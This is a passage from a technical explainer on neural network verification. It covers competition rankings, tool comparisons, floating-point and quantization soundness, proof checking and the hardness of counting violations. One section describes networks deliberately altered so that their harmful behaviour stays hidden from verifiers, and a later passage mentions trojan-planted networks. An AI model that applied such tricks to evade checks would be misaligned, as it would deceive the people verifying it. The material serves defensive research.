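| CORA | 987.2 | 1,872 | 926 | 946 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,101 | 747 | 354 |
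| nnenum | 740.3 | 1,596 | 810 | 786 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,439 | 1,122 | 317 |

NNV ranked above nnenum despite solving about 500 fewer instances, because it entered 15 benchmarks and nnenum entered only 11. Scores from the two years aren't comparable, since both the benchmarks and the competing tools changed.

### The networks behind the scores

The table shows the share of instances that α,β-CROWN and the third-placed PyRAT each solved on 12 of the 2026 benchmarks. The parameters are the network's weights and biases.

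| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (photographs) | 138 million | 150,528 | 100% | 83.3% |
| cGAN (image generators) | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 95.2% | 90.5% |
| NN4Sys (databases and video streaming) | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 100% | 84.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet (photographs) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 88.5% | 55.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 80.0% | 59.5% |
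| Traffic signs (binarized networks) | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 80.0% | 2.2% |
| CORA (image classifiers) | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 84.4% | 83.3% |
| ml4acopf (power grids) | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | 98.6% | 58.0% |
| ViT (vision transformers) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 61.5% | 35.0% |
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 30 | 100% | 96.9% |
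| LSNC-ReLU (drone control) | 275 | 6 | 100% | 10.0% |

α,β-CROWN also solved 91.7 percent of the instances on YOLO, an object-detection benchmark, and 63.3 percent on Challenging Certified Training. On each of the other ten benchmarks it solved at least 98 percent.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a problem is. VGG16 is by far the largest network here, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Some of these properties allow only a single pixel to change, so proving them gives no guarantee about changes to the rest of the image. The largest image generators are also easier to verify than their size suggests, because only five inputs vary.

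By contrast, the LSNC-ReLU network has just 275 parameters, yet only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of its properties. These properties concern the stability of a simulated drone over a range of states, a much larger region than the set of slightly altered versions of a photograph.

Verifiers are far from handling the networks in common use, as the benchmark's two vision transformers show. Current language models are also transformers, but these two have only two or three layers and classify about 60 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Their designers kept them shallow and narrow and replaced one standard component to make verification easier. Even so, α,β-CROWN proved robustness for only 123 of the 200 images when each pixel value could change by at most one brightness level out of 255.

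ACT reported proofs for all 200, but this result needs confirmation. The benchmark's designers had removed images for which an attack found a counterexample, so a false proof could easily go unnoticed. ACT also proved only 35 of the 200 properties on CIFAR-100, and the organizers counted ten of its results on other benchmarks as incorrect.

safeNLP involves language, but its classifiers have a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier checks only the small classifier that reads this list. The proofs cover a box of such lists and don't cover the language model.

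No tool proved any property on the traffic-sign benchmark. α,β-CROWN solved 36 instances, all of which had counterexamples. The benchmark's networks are partly or fully binarized, so they are not the kind that tools built for full-precision networks handle best.

### How the choice of problems affects the success rates

A tool's success rate on a benchmark is different from the share of ordinary inputs it can handle. For example, the designers of the CIFAR-100 benchmark removed images that plain CROWN could already prove robust. SuperSimple found 33 counterexamples on this benchmark but no proofs of robustness.

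To build Challenging Certified Training, its designer first ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each of six classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The tool reached a verdict on 95 percent of them. The designer then chose ten images per classifier, including three that had timed out and three that had taken more than 100 seconds. α,β-CROWN solved 63.3 percent of this harder selection.

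The ACAS Xu benchmark, which took Reluplex hours in 2017, is now too easy to distinguish the best tools from one another. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 instances within a limit of 116 seconds, and α,β-CROWN took less than three seconds on most of them.

### Results without tuning

Teams see the competition's benchmarks before they submit their tools, so they can choose settings to suit each one. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (König, Bosman and colleagues, 2024) instead tested eight complete verifiers with their default settings, as a user without special expertise would run them.

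They collected 79 image classifiers from earlier research, 41 for handwritten digits and 38 for CIFAR-10, and tried to verify 100 images on each. Each tool had one hour per problem. The experiments took about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time.

The table shows how many problems each tool solved on the ReLU networks without pooling layers, with pixel changes of up to 0.012. There were 2,500 problems for each set of images.

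| Tool | Hardware | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | GPU | 2,247 | 1,828 |
| MN-BaB | GPU | 2,103 | 1,639 |
| BaDNB | GPU | 1,188 | 2,332 |
| VeriNet | CPU | 1,799 | 841 |
| nnenum | CPU | 1,754 | 76 |
| Marabou | CPU | 1,001 | 400 |
| Neurify | CPU | 871 | 915 |
| BaBSB | CPU | 358 | 307 |

β-CROWN, the method at the core of α,β-CROWN, solved the most problems on digit images, while BaDNB solved about 500 more than any other tool on CIFAR-10. The ranking also depended on the size of the perturbation region. On digit networks, Marabou solved far fewer problems than most other CPU tools when the region was small, but as many or more when it was large.

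Different tools also solved different problems. König and colleagues calculated that running Neurify and VeriNet for half an hour each would solve 963 CIFAR-10 problems, while Neurify alone solved 915 in an hour. The gain on digits was smaller, from 1,799 for VeriNet alone to 1,817 for VeriNet and nnenum together.

Software compatibility explains much of the difference between the tools. All five CPU tools failed on at least 1,400 of the 2,500 CIFAR-10 problems because of unsupported network structures or unexplained errors, not time or memory limits. Neurify rejected some digit networks only because they stored images in a format it didn't support. Some of these failures may come from the common interface the researchers used to run the CPU tools, which included an outdated version of VeriNet.

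The study therefore gives strong evidence that a user can't rely on any one tool to work on every network, but weaker evidence that no verification algorithm is best overall. The tool versions it tested are now several years old.

The competition's rankings partly reflect how well each team tuned its tool. NNV's developers, for example, choose a different sequence of methods for each benchmark. NeuralSAT's developers say it needs no tuning, so its second place in 2025 is probably a better guide to how it would perform on a new network. α,β-CROWN's lead may shrink for a user who runs it with default settings, but the two comparisons use different networks, hardware and versions, so they can't show by how much. Kaulen and colleagues suggest that future competitions could involve less tuning.

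### The tools side by side

Most of these tools return a verdict and, if the network is not robust, one counterexample. Only PROVERO and the tool of Boetius and colleagues measure the violation rate. The "Complete?" column refers to ReLU networks.

| Tool | Family | Complete? | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex, Marabou | constraint solving with case splits | yes | verdict and counterexample; Marabou can add a checkable proof |
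| MIPVerify | integer programming | yes | verdict and counterexample, or the smallest change that causes an error |
| nnenum | star sets | yes | verdict and counterexample |
| NNV, n2v | star sets | yes, in exact mode | verdict and counterexample; NNV can also return all counterexamples |
| α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck | linear bounds with branch and bound | yes | verdict and counterexample |
| BaDNB, MN-BaB, VeriNet, Neurify, BaBSB | bounds with branch and bound | yes | verdict and counterexample |
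| NeuralSAT | bounds with learned logical rules | yes | verdict and counterexample |
| PyRAT | zonotopes with branch and bound | yes | verdict and counterexample |
| CORA, Bright, ACT, Agate | bounds with branch and bound | in principle, with enough splitting | verdict and counterexample |
| SuperSimple | attack, then linear bounds | no | verdict and counterexample, or "unknown" |
| SobolBox | sampling and optimization | no | counterexample, or a "robust" verdict without proof |
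| Tool of Boetius and colleagues | branch and bound on probabilities | bounds tighten as it runs | guaranteed bounds on the violation rate |
| PROVERO | random sampling | no, its answers are probably sound | whether the violation rate is below a chosen limit |

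## Does a proof about real numbers hold for the network as it runs?

A proof about the real-number version of a network doesn't always hold for the network that a computer runs. The computer rounds the result of almost every addition and multiplication, and this rounding can change the network's answer if the margin is close to zero. Verifiers also make rounding errors, and their code can contain bugs.

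Rounding can make the two-input network lose its robustness. At t = 1.00000001, its smallest margin in real arithmetic is 0.00000001, so it is robust. But 32-bit floating point rounds t to exactly 1, so both classes score 1 at the point (1, 0.5) and the network no longer prefers the correct one. In 64-bit floating point, the network still prefers the correct class at that point.

### Why the order of addition matters

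A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits. Between 2^24 = 16,777,216 and 2^25, it can represent only even whole numbers, so 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. The same three numbers can therefore have two different sums:

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

In 64-bit arithmetic, both orders give 1.

The mathematical definition of a network doesn't specify an order of addition, because over the real numbers every order gives the same sum. In practice, the order depends on the processor, the software library and the number of images the network processes at once, according to *No Soundness in the Real World*, by Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity. It can also vary from one run to the next.

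Some bounding tools account for their own rounding errors by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. The range then always contains the real-number result, but it may not contain the deployed network's result. For example, if the tool adds the three numbers above in the second order, its range contains only 1, while hardware that uses the first order outputs 0.

Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic bounds the deployed network's result if it uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding as the network. If the order is unknown or random, the verifier needs to find the orders that give the lowest and highest results. They suspect that this problem is NP-hard.

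### Networks that verifiers wrongly certified

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) looked for false proofs by MIPVerify. Jia and Rinard trained one classifier on handwritten digits and one on CIFAR-10. For each classifier, they took 32 images that MIPVerify had proved robust. They adjusted the brightness of each image until MIPVerify could only just certify it, then searched the perturbation region for a misclassified version.

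They ran this search on five implementations of the same networks, all available in PyTorch. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image that MIPVerify had ruled out. The fastest but least accurate method of computing the convolutional layers accounted for 32 of the 82.

The networks were not tampered with, but the images were deliberately borderline, so the result is weak evidence of how often ordinary proofs fail. The search succeeded from every starting image with a margin below 0.00000083, and the largest starting margin at which it succeeded was 0.00032. An error would be unlikely on these networks if the smallest margin were much larger than that. But Jia and Rinard warn against relying on a fixed safety threshold, because a network can scale its scores and their rounding errors by any factor.

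CROWN's loose bounds gave some protection against false proofs. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images but for none of the borderline versions, so it proved nothing false about them. However, it did report a false proof for a network that Jia and Rinard had designed to cause one.

In 2021, Zombori and colleagues also designed a network to mislead verifiers by exploiting numerical errors in the solvers that some of them use. Szász and colleagues repeated this test and found that MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly gave false proofs, but DeepPoly, DeepZ, GCP-CROWN and the 64-bit version of β-CROWN did not.

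They then tested these tools and one more, RefineZono, on networks they had altered to behave differently in different computing environments. With the same weights, one network classified 98.11 percent of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 percent in 32-bit arithmetic. The accuracy of another, running in PyTorch on a GPU, rose from 0.11 to 98.11 percent when it processed ten images at a time instead of one, again with the same weights.

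The eight verifiers ran in ten configurations because β-CROWN had three. The table shows how many of the ten missed the altered behaviour and certified at least some images as robust.

| What triggers the altered behaviour | Configurations with false proofs |
|---|---|
| Precision | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easiest test | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder test | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest test | 10 of 10 |

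The network in the hardest test never misbehaved in the eight environments the researchers tried, so its risk remains theoretical. The other failures show that a network's supplier can hide harmful behaviour from a verifier. This matters most when a company verifies a network from a source it doesn't trust.

### Counterexamples that depend on the hardware

Rounding can also change whether a counterexample is valid. In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another. They therefore published two sets of results, one with no tolerance when checking counterexamples and one with a tolerance of one millionth.

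With the tolerance, NNV's score fell from 796.4 to 697.3, while nnenum's barely changed, so the two swapped fifth and sixth place. The drop came from proofs that the organizers counted as incorrect once the tolerance led them to accept counterexamples for the same instances.

| Tool | Incorrect results without tolerance | Incorrect results with tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
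| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |

The extra errors are not necessarily false proofs. Ladner and colleagues point out that a tolerance relaxes the property being checked, so one tool can correctly prove the original property while another finds a counterexample to the relaxed one.

Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must lie exactly within the allowed region, and the organizers run the network on it with fixed software versions on a CPU. If the outputs violate the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and overrides another tool's proof. If the outputs fall short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but the counterexample doesn't override a proof. The result in borderline cases still depends on the arithmetic of the chosen software.

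### Testing verifiers on problems with known answers

Comparing tools exposes a false proof only if one of them finds a counterexample. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for every instance of a vision transformer benchmark, and no other tool found a counterexample. Zhou and colleagues recount that the proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. This is another reason to be cautious about ACT's 200 proofs on the same benchmark in 2026.

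SoundnessBench, the set of networks with planted counterexamples from the first section, avoids this problem. Marabou's 2023 version reported false proofs for 29 of the 206 counterexamples that attacks had missed. These were all in two vision transformers and one network with a smooth activation function. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each reported 10 false proofs when they split neurons, because of the pooling error in the library they share. All 10 were in two networks with average pooling, which replaces each small patch of values with its average. The library assumed that neighbouring patches never overlap, but in these networks they did. PyRAT reported no false proofs, but it didn't support the transformers.

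The SAT ReLU benchmark consists of networks translated from 3-SAT formulas, 50 with a solution and 50 without, each with 2 to 100 variables. The networks have one hidden layer, and the translation is much like the one in the hardness proof in an earlier section. A network violates its property exactly when its formula has a solution, so the correct answer is known in advance.

Ladner and colleagues report these results for 2026, when SAT ReLU had 100 instances and SoundnessBench had 60:

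| Tool | SAT ReLU: solved | SAT ReLU: incorrect | SoundnessBench: solved | SoundnessBench: incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 100 | 0 | 59 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 100 | 0 | 53 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 100 | 0 | 27 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 89 | 0 | 21 | 0 |
| CORA | 99 | 1 | 14 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 65 | 14 | 11 | 0 |

"Incorrect" includes reported violations without a valid counterexample, so these numbers are upper limits on false proofs. The same is true of the main-track totals, in which Agate had 955 incorrect results, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox 2, and CORA and α,β-CROWN one each. Agate, an unfinished tool, received credit for no counterexamples, which suggests that many of its incorrect results were violations reported without a valid one. Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, Bright and n2v had no incorrect results.

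A clean record on these benchmarks is encouraging but limited evidence, because the networks are small and artificial, and a bug in a type of layer they don't contain would go unnoticed. The competition doesn't yet use the known answers to settle disagreements, though Ladner and colleagues list this as an idea for future editions.

### Proofs that a separate program can check

Testing a verifier can find bugs but can't show that none remain. Proving its code correct would show this, but *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) considers such a proof close to infeasible for a mature tool. Instead, the verifier can produce a proof with each "robust" verdict, and a smaller program can check it. Only this checker then needs to be proved correct, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains.

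Marabou's proofs are trees with a contradiction for each case. Each contradiction is a list of multipliers for combining the constraints. The Farkas lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that such a list exists whenever the constraints have no solution. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) explains that the checker only has to follow the tree and calculate these combinations, without searching or dividing. Avoiding division makes it less prone to numerical errors.

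If a rounding error led the solver to declare the two-input network robust at t = 0.95, the checker would reject the proof. For the case with both neurons on, the constraints imply only that h1 + h2 is at most 1. This doesn't contradict a sum above 0.95, so no valid list of multipliers exists.

The main drawback is the size of the proofs, which may have to be extremely long in the worst case because proving robustness is coNP-complete. The verifier may also have to switch off some of its optimizations to produce them.

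Two papers from 2025 reduce this overhead. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* removes unnecessary parts of a proof, which made proofs 37 to 82 percent smaller on average and cut checking time by 30 to 88 percent. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* first verifies a simplified network whose possible outputs include those of the original. Any verifier can do this step, even one that can't produce proofs. The method generates a proof only if this step succeeds, and the proof covers both the simplified network and its relationship to the original.

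The checker can have bugs too. Marabou's first checker was written in C++ and used floating-point arithmetic, so its results were open to the same doubts as the verifier's. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a replacement written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. The developers proved the checking algorithm correct, along with the version of the Farkas lemma it relies on. An early version, in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), let users trade reliability for speed by using unverified data structures or accepting parts of a proof unchecked.

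Newer work extends the idea beyond Marabou. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proposes a checker that calculates with exact fractions. The time it takes to check each contradiction grows in proportion to the size of the constraints and the length of the fractions. *TorchLean* (2026) builds on Lean, a language for writing machine-checked mathematics. It can accept bounds from outside solvers without assuming those solvers are correct, because a small checker examines the results.

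A verifier that computes with exact fractions avoids rounding errors in its proof, but the deployed network can still have them. Szász and colleagues stress that even a proof made with exact arithmetic is about the real-number network, and applies to the deployed network only if that network also calculates exactly. Jia and Rinard knew of no deep learning library that offered exact arithmetic. They recommend stating which implementations a verifier's proofs cover.

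### Why the proof doesn't carry over to a quantized network

Quantization causes much larger rounding errors than 32-bit floating point does. Rounding a number between 1 and 2 to 32-bit floating point changes it by at most about 0.00000006. In the 8-bit format from the first section, which has steps of 1/16, the change can be up to 0.03125, about half a million times as much.

The two-input network at t = 1.1 is robust over the real numbers, with a smallest margin of 0.1. Suppose a device reads inputs in steps of 0.125 but stores t and the neurons' outputs in steps of 0.25, rounding halves up. At the point (1, 0.375), the calculation changes as follows:

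| | Real numbers | Quantized |
|---|---|---|
| t | 1.1 | 1 |
| h1 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| h2 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| Margin | 0.1 | −0.25 |

The real-number proof is correct, but the quantized network misclassifies this point.

Adding bits doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (2020), Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner showed that a network can be robust at one number of bits, not robust at a higher number, and robust again at a still higher one. Quantization can also remove a counterexample that exists in the real-number network. So neither a proof nor a counterexample for the real-number network automatically holds for the quantized one.

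An analysis of quantized arithmetic can be easier to match to the deployed network than an analysis of floating-point arithmetic. Fixed-point numbers are integers with a scaling factor, and adding integers gives the same result in any order, as long as no intermediate sum overflows. An exact model of the calculation then applies to any device that follows the same rounding rules.

Jia and Rinard suggest a way to make the verifier and the deployed network agree exactly on floating-point hardware. If all activations are multiples of a step s0 and all weights are multiples of a step s1, every exact product and sum is a multiple of s0·s1. If s0·s1 is also more than twice an upper bound on the hardware's error, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple of s0·s1 recovers the exact value. The developer has to train and verify a network with these coarser values.

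## Why is counting misclassified inputs harder than finding one?

A search for a misclassified input can stop as soon as it finds one, but a count has to cover the whole region. Deciding whether a misclassified input exists is NP-complete, while counting them belongs to #P, a class whose hardest problems researchers widely believe to be much harder than NP-complete ones.

### The violation rate of the two-input network

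For any t between 0 and 1, the two-input network misclassifies this share of the unit square:

violation rate = (1 − t)(3 − t)/4

The formula comes from adding up the misclassified area in each of the four triangles that the on/off patterns create.

| Neurons on | Misclassified part | Shape | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | – | 0 |
| h1 | x1 + x2 > 1 + t | triangle with base 1 − t and height (1 − t)/2 | (1 − t)²/4 |
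| h2 | x1 − x2 > t | the same triangle, mirrored | (1 − t)²/4 |
| both | x1 > (1 + t)/2 | strip of width (1 − t)/2, with sides of length t and 1 | (1 − t²)/4 |

The areas add up to (1 − t)²/2 + (1 − t²)/4, which simplifies to the formula above. It gives 14.1 percent at t = 0.75 and 2.6 percent at t = 0.95. As t approaches zero, the rate approaches three quarters, because the network still classifies the left-hand triangle correctly.

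If an existence verifier happens to try the "both on" pattern first, it finds the point (1, 0.5) with one linear program and can stop. A counter that stopped there would report 10.9 percent at t = 0.75 and miss the two small triangles. A counter also has to check the left-hand triangle to establish that it adds nothing to the total.

Counting is harder than finding one misclassified input only when the network has such inputs. If the network is robust, an existence verifier must also rule out every pattern, and its proof shows that the count is zero.

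### Counts, volumes and probabilities

The size of the misclassified set can be a number of grid points, a volume or a probability. On a grid, the number of misclassified inputs depends mostly on how fine the grid is. These are the counts for the two-input network at t = 0.75, with evenly spaced values from 0 to 1 for each input:

| Values per input | Grid points | Misclassified points | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
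| 3 | 9 | 3 | 33.3 percent |
| 11 | 121 | 24 | 19.8 percent |
| 101 | 10,201 | 1,469 | 14.4 percent |
| 1,001 | 1,002,001 | 140,875 | 14.06 percent |

As the grid becomes finer, the number of misclassified points grows without limit, while their share of all grid points approaches the misclassified area. A count of zero doesn't rule out errors between the grid points. For example, a coarse grid might consist of only the centres of the square's four quarters, such as (0.75, 0.25). The network classifies all four correctly but misclassifies other inputs in the square.

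A count of violation points means little to a reader who doesn't know the grid of inputs, so the violation rate is more useful. For one ACAS Xu network, Marzari and colleagues report at least 23,547 violation points, with inputs rounded to three decimal places. They calculate this number from a violation rate of at least 2.35 percent. But 23,547 is 2.35 percent of 1,001 × 1,001, the size of a grid over two inputs, and the network has five. With 1,001 values for each of the five inputs, the same rate would give about 24 trillion violation points.

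The grid also affects how precisely a tool can estimate the violation rate. When Marzari and colleagues rounded the inputs to one decimal place, their approximate method could only place the rate within a range about 65 percentage points wide. With three decimal places, the range was less than three points wide.

Measuring volume doesn't require choosing a grid, but the volume can be far from the probability of an error if some inputs are more likely than others. Suppose the density of x1 falls linearly from 2 at x1 = 0 to zero at x1 = 1, and every value of x2 is equally likely. At t = 0.75, the probability of a misclassified input is 2.1 percent, although the misclassified area is still 14.1 percent.

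A tool for one of these measures can sometimes be used for another. Dividing a count by the number of grid points gives a probability if every grid point is equally likely. The survey *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* (Zhang, Ge and Ma, 2020) reports that the volume of a shape is often close to the number of whole-number points in it and much faster to compute. But the two can differ greatly, as when a thin sliver passes between the grid lines and so has a volume but contains no grid points.

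### What #P-complete means

An NP problem, such as existence verification, is to decide whether any proposed solution passes a quick check. The class #P, pronounced "sharp P", contains the matching problems of counting how many pass. A counting problem is #P-complete if it belongs to #P and a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in #P. The standard example is #3-SAT, which is counting the solutions of a 3-SAT formula.

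Anyone who can count solutions can also decide whether one exists, by checking whether the count is above zero. The reverse doesn't seem to hold. If a logical formula contains no "not", such as "(A or B) and (B or C)", finding a solution is trivial, because setting every variable to true always works. But Zhang, Ge and Ma note that counting the solutions of such formulas is still intractable.

Marzari and colleagues prove that counting a network's violations is #P-complete. The problem is in #P because running the network on a grid point quickly shows whether that point is a violation. To prove that it is as hard as any other problem in #P, they need a translation from 3-SAT formulas to networks that preserves the number of solutions. For an NP-completeness proof, the translation only has to preserve whether a solution exists. The translation in the Reluplex paper also preserves the number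 as long as every input is 0 or 1, because each satisfying assignment then corresponds to exactly one violation.

The classifier that an earlier section built from a 3-SAT formula shows why this works. Its region is the box of all inputs between 0 and 1, and the grid here consists only of the corners of that box. At each corner,

margin = (number of clauses that the assignment leaves unsatisfied) − ½

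The margin is negative exactly when every clause is satisfied, so the number of misclassified corners equals the number of solutions. For a formula with the single clause "A or B or not C", the margin is ½ at the corner where A and B are false and C is true. It is −½ at the other seven corners, which are the formula's seven solutions.

The restriction to inputs of 0 and 1 matters because the Reluplex construction for fractional inputs was meant to accept values close to 0 or 1 as well. On a fine grid, several accepted points could then represent the same assignment, so the number of accepted points would no longer match the number of satisfying assignments. Marzari and colleagues write that a finer grid can replace the restriction, but they don't treat this step carefully enough. The repaired construction in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* avoids the problem because it accepts only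 inputs of exactly 0 or 1. Its solutions match the satisfying assignments one to one, even when inputs can be any real numbers. These solutions are isolated points with a total volume of zero, so this argument applies to counts and not to volumes.

*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* gives a complete proof of a sharper result: counting is #P-complete even for networks that take a single number as input and have three neurons per layer, provided the count covers only a specific finite set of inputs. Each of these inputs encodes a truth assignment in its base-4 digits, with 1 for true and 3 for false. With two variables, the four possible inputs are 5/16, 7/16, 13/16 and 15/16. The network extracts the digits one at a time and outputs the number of unsatisfied clauses, so its output is zero exactly when the assignment is a solution.

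The same construction shows that it is also hard to answer the simpler question of whether the output is zero for more than half of the inputs in the set. This problem is complete for PP, the class of yes-or-no problems that ask whether a majority of the possible solutions pass a check. A tool that only has to decide whether a violation rate exceeds 50 percent therefore still faces a hard problem in the worst case. It is not known how hard counting is for such narrow networks over all real inputs between 0 and 1.

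### Exact volume is hard even without hidden neurons

Computing the volume of misclassified inputs is hard even for a linear classifier with no hidden neurons. Suppose the classifier's margin is b − a·x and each of its n inputs ranges from 0 to 1. Finding a counterexample is easy because the margin is lowest when every input with a positive weight is 1 and every other input is 0, so a verifier only has to check that one corner.

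The exact violation rate is the volume that a single flat cut removes from a cube. Dyer and Frieze proved in 1988 that computing this volume is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in #P (recounted in Gunluk, 2026, *Deterministic Volume Estimation of Truncated Hypercubes*). One known formula for the volume has a term for each corner of the cube, or 2^784 terms for a 784-pixel greyscale image.

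Checking whether a misclassified input exists takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons is bounded by a constant, but computing the exact volume of the misclassified inputs is #P-hard even with no ReLU neurons.

An approximate volume is much easier to compute for such a classifier. Gunluk's algorithm returns a value between the true volume and 1 + ε times the true volume, for a chosen ε. For a single flat cut, it scales up the cube and approximately counts the whole-number points on one side. This takes a number of arithmetic operations that grows roughly with n³/ε, and the algorithm uses no random numbers.

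For a ReLU network, a tool has to measure a separate polytope for each on/off pattern that contains errors. The survey by Zhang, Ge and Ma gives an idea of what was practical in 2020:

| Task | Typical limit |
|---|---|
| Exact volume of a polytope | about 10 dimensions |
| Exact number of whole-number points in a polytope | about 16 dimensions, or 7 in hard random cases |
| Volume estimate from random walks inside the polytope | dozens of dimensions |

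An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, within all of these limits, so the main obstacle is the number of polytopes, which can reach hundreds of thousands. A network that classifies digit images has 784 inputs, and even a single polytope is then far too large for an exact calculation.

### Why counting began with binarized networks

In a binarized network, each input is a single bit, so the number of possible inputs is finite and there is no grid to choose. Each neuron also reduces to a simple logical condition. Take a neuron that outputs 1 if

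x1 − x2 + x3 − 1 ≥ 0

and 0 otherwise, where all the inputs are 0 or 1. This is the same as requiring at least two of the statements "x1 is 1", "x2 is 0" and "x3 is 1" to be true, which is the case for four of the eight possible inputs. Every neuron in a binarized network has this "at least k of n" form. The whole network therefore becomes a logical formula, and programs that count the solutions of formulas existed long before anyone applied them to neural networks.

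*Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* introduced the tool NPAQ in 2019. NPAQ first translates the network and the property into clauses, the form that SAT solvers accept. This translation adds variables for intermediate results, which can distort the count. If one of them could be either true or false without affecting anything else, every input would have two solutions and the count would double. A tool that only looks for one solution wouldn't be affected. NPAQ avoids the error by counting only distinct assignments to chosen variables, such as the network's inputs.

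The number of solutions may be far too large to list them one by one, so NPAQ uses an approximate model counter based on random hash constraints:

1. The counter adds a random parity constraint to the formula. The constraint selects each variable with a probability of one half and requires an even (or odd) number of the selected variables to be true. Each solution has a 50 percent chance of meeting it.
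2. The counter keeps adding such constraints until only a small number of solutions remain.
3. A SAT solver lists the remaining solutions.
4. The counter multiplies their number by 2 for each constraint it added.

Suppose a formula has a million solutions. After 15 parity constraints, about 31 should remain. If the solver finds 30, the estimate is 30 × 2^15 = 983,040. The counter repeats the procedure with new random constraints to make a large error unlikely.

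The user chooses a tolerance ε and an error probability δ, and the reported count r then satisfies

true count ÷ (1 + ε) ≤ r ≤ true count × (1 + ε)

with a probability of at least 1 − δ. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a true count of 1,000 leads to a result between 909 and 1,100 in at least 95 percent of runs. The tolerance is relative, so the estimate remains informative even if only a tiny share of the inputs are misclassified.

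This guarantee requires the estimate to be zero exactly when the true count is zero. An approximate counter that meets it therefore also determines whether a misclassified input exists, so it can't be fast on every network unless NP-complete problems have fast randomized solutions. NPAQ is also subject to this limit. It leaves the hard part to the SAT solver, which is often fast in practice but can take exponential time.

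In tests, NPAQ handled networks with 6,280 to 51,410 parameters and one to three hidden layers of 50 to 200 neurons each. The researchers trained 84 such networks on handwritten digits and census records and derived 1,056 formulas from them. NPAQ solved 97.1 percent of the formulas within 24 hours each. Its running time didn't depend on the size of the true count.

For robustness, the region consisted of all images that differ from the original in at most k bits. A 100-bit image has about 79 million such neighbours for k = 5. Two training methods meant to protect against attacks unexpectedly produced networks with more misclassified inputs than the ordinary networks had. NPAQ also measured networks with a planted "trojan", a pattern that makes the network give an answer chosen by the attacker. The attack's success rate on test images sometimes differed considerably from its rate over all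 inputs that contain the pattern.

### Exact counts from decision diagrams

A binary decision diagram can give an exact count. It is a chart of yes-or-no questions about the input bits, in which each path ends in "true" or "false". The diagram stays small if many paths share the same remaining questions and outcomes, because it stores those only once. Once the diagram is complete, a program can count the inputs that lead to "true" in a single pass, without listing them.

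"At least k of n" conditions suit this format well. The diagram only has to record how many of the statements about the bits read so far are true, not which ones, so its size grows with k·(n − k). For k = 50 and n = 100, it needs a few thousand nodes to represent a condition on 2^100 possible inputs.

BDD4BNN, a tool from 2021, builds such a diagram for each neuron's condition and combines them into one for the whole network. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks*, extended it into BNNQuanalyst, which also runs parts of the work in parallel. An earlier method treated the network largely as a black box and learned the diagram by querying a SAT solver many times. BNNQuanalyst handled networks with 784 inputs and 200 hidden neurons, while the earlier method was limited to about 64 inputs and 5 hidden neurons.

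Zhang and colleagues report that BNNQuanalyst gives exact answers and was, on average, hundreds of times as fast as NPAQ. The diagram can also be used to answer other questions, such as how many inputs the network assigns to each wrong class. The weak point is the combination step, because the intermediate diagrams can become very large. BNNQuanalyst keeps them smaller by first working out which values can reach each block of layers from the chosen region, then leaving out parts of the diagram that no input in the region would use.

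### Counts that come with a proof

Like any verifier, a model counter can contain bugs. A wrong count is harder to notice than a wrong counterexample, because a single run of the network can check a counterexample but not a count. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents a solver and an approximate counter whose answers come with a proof that a separate program checks.

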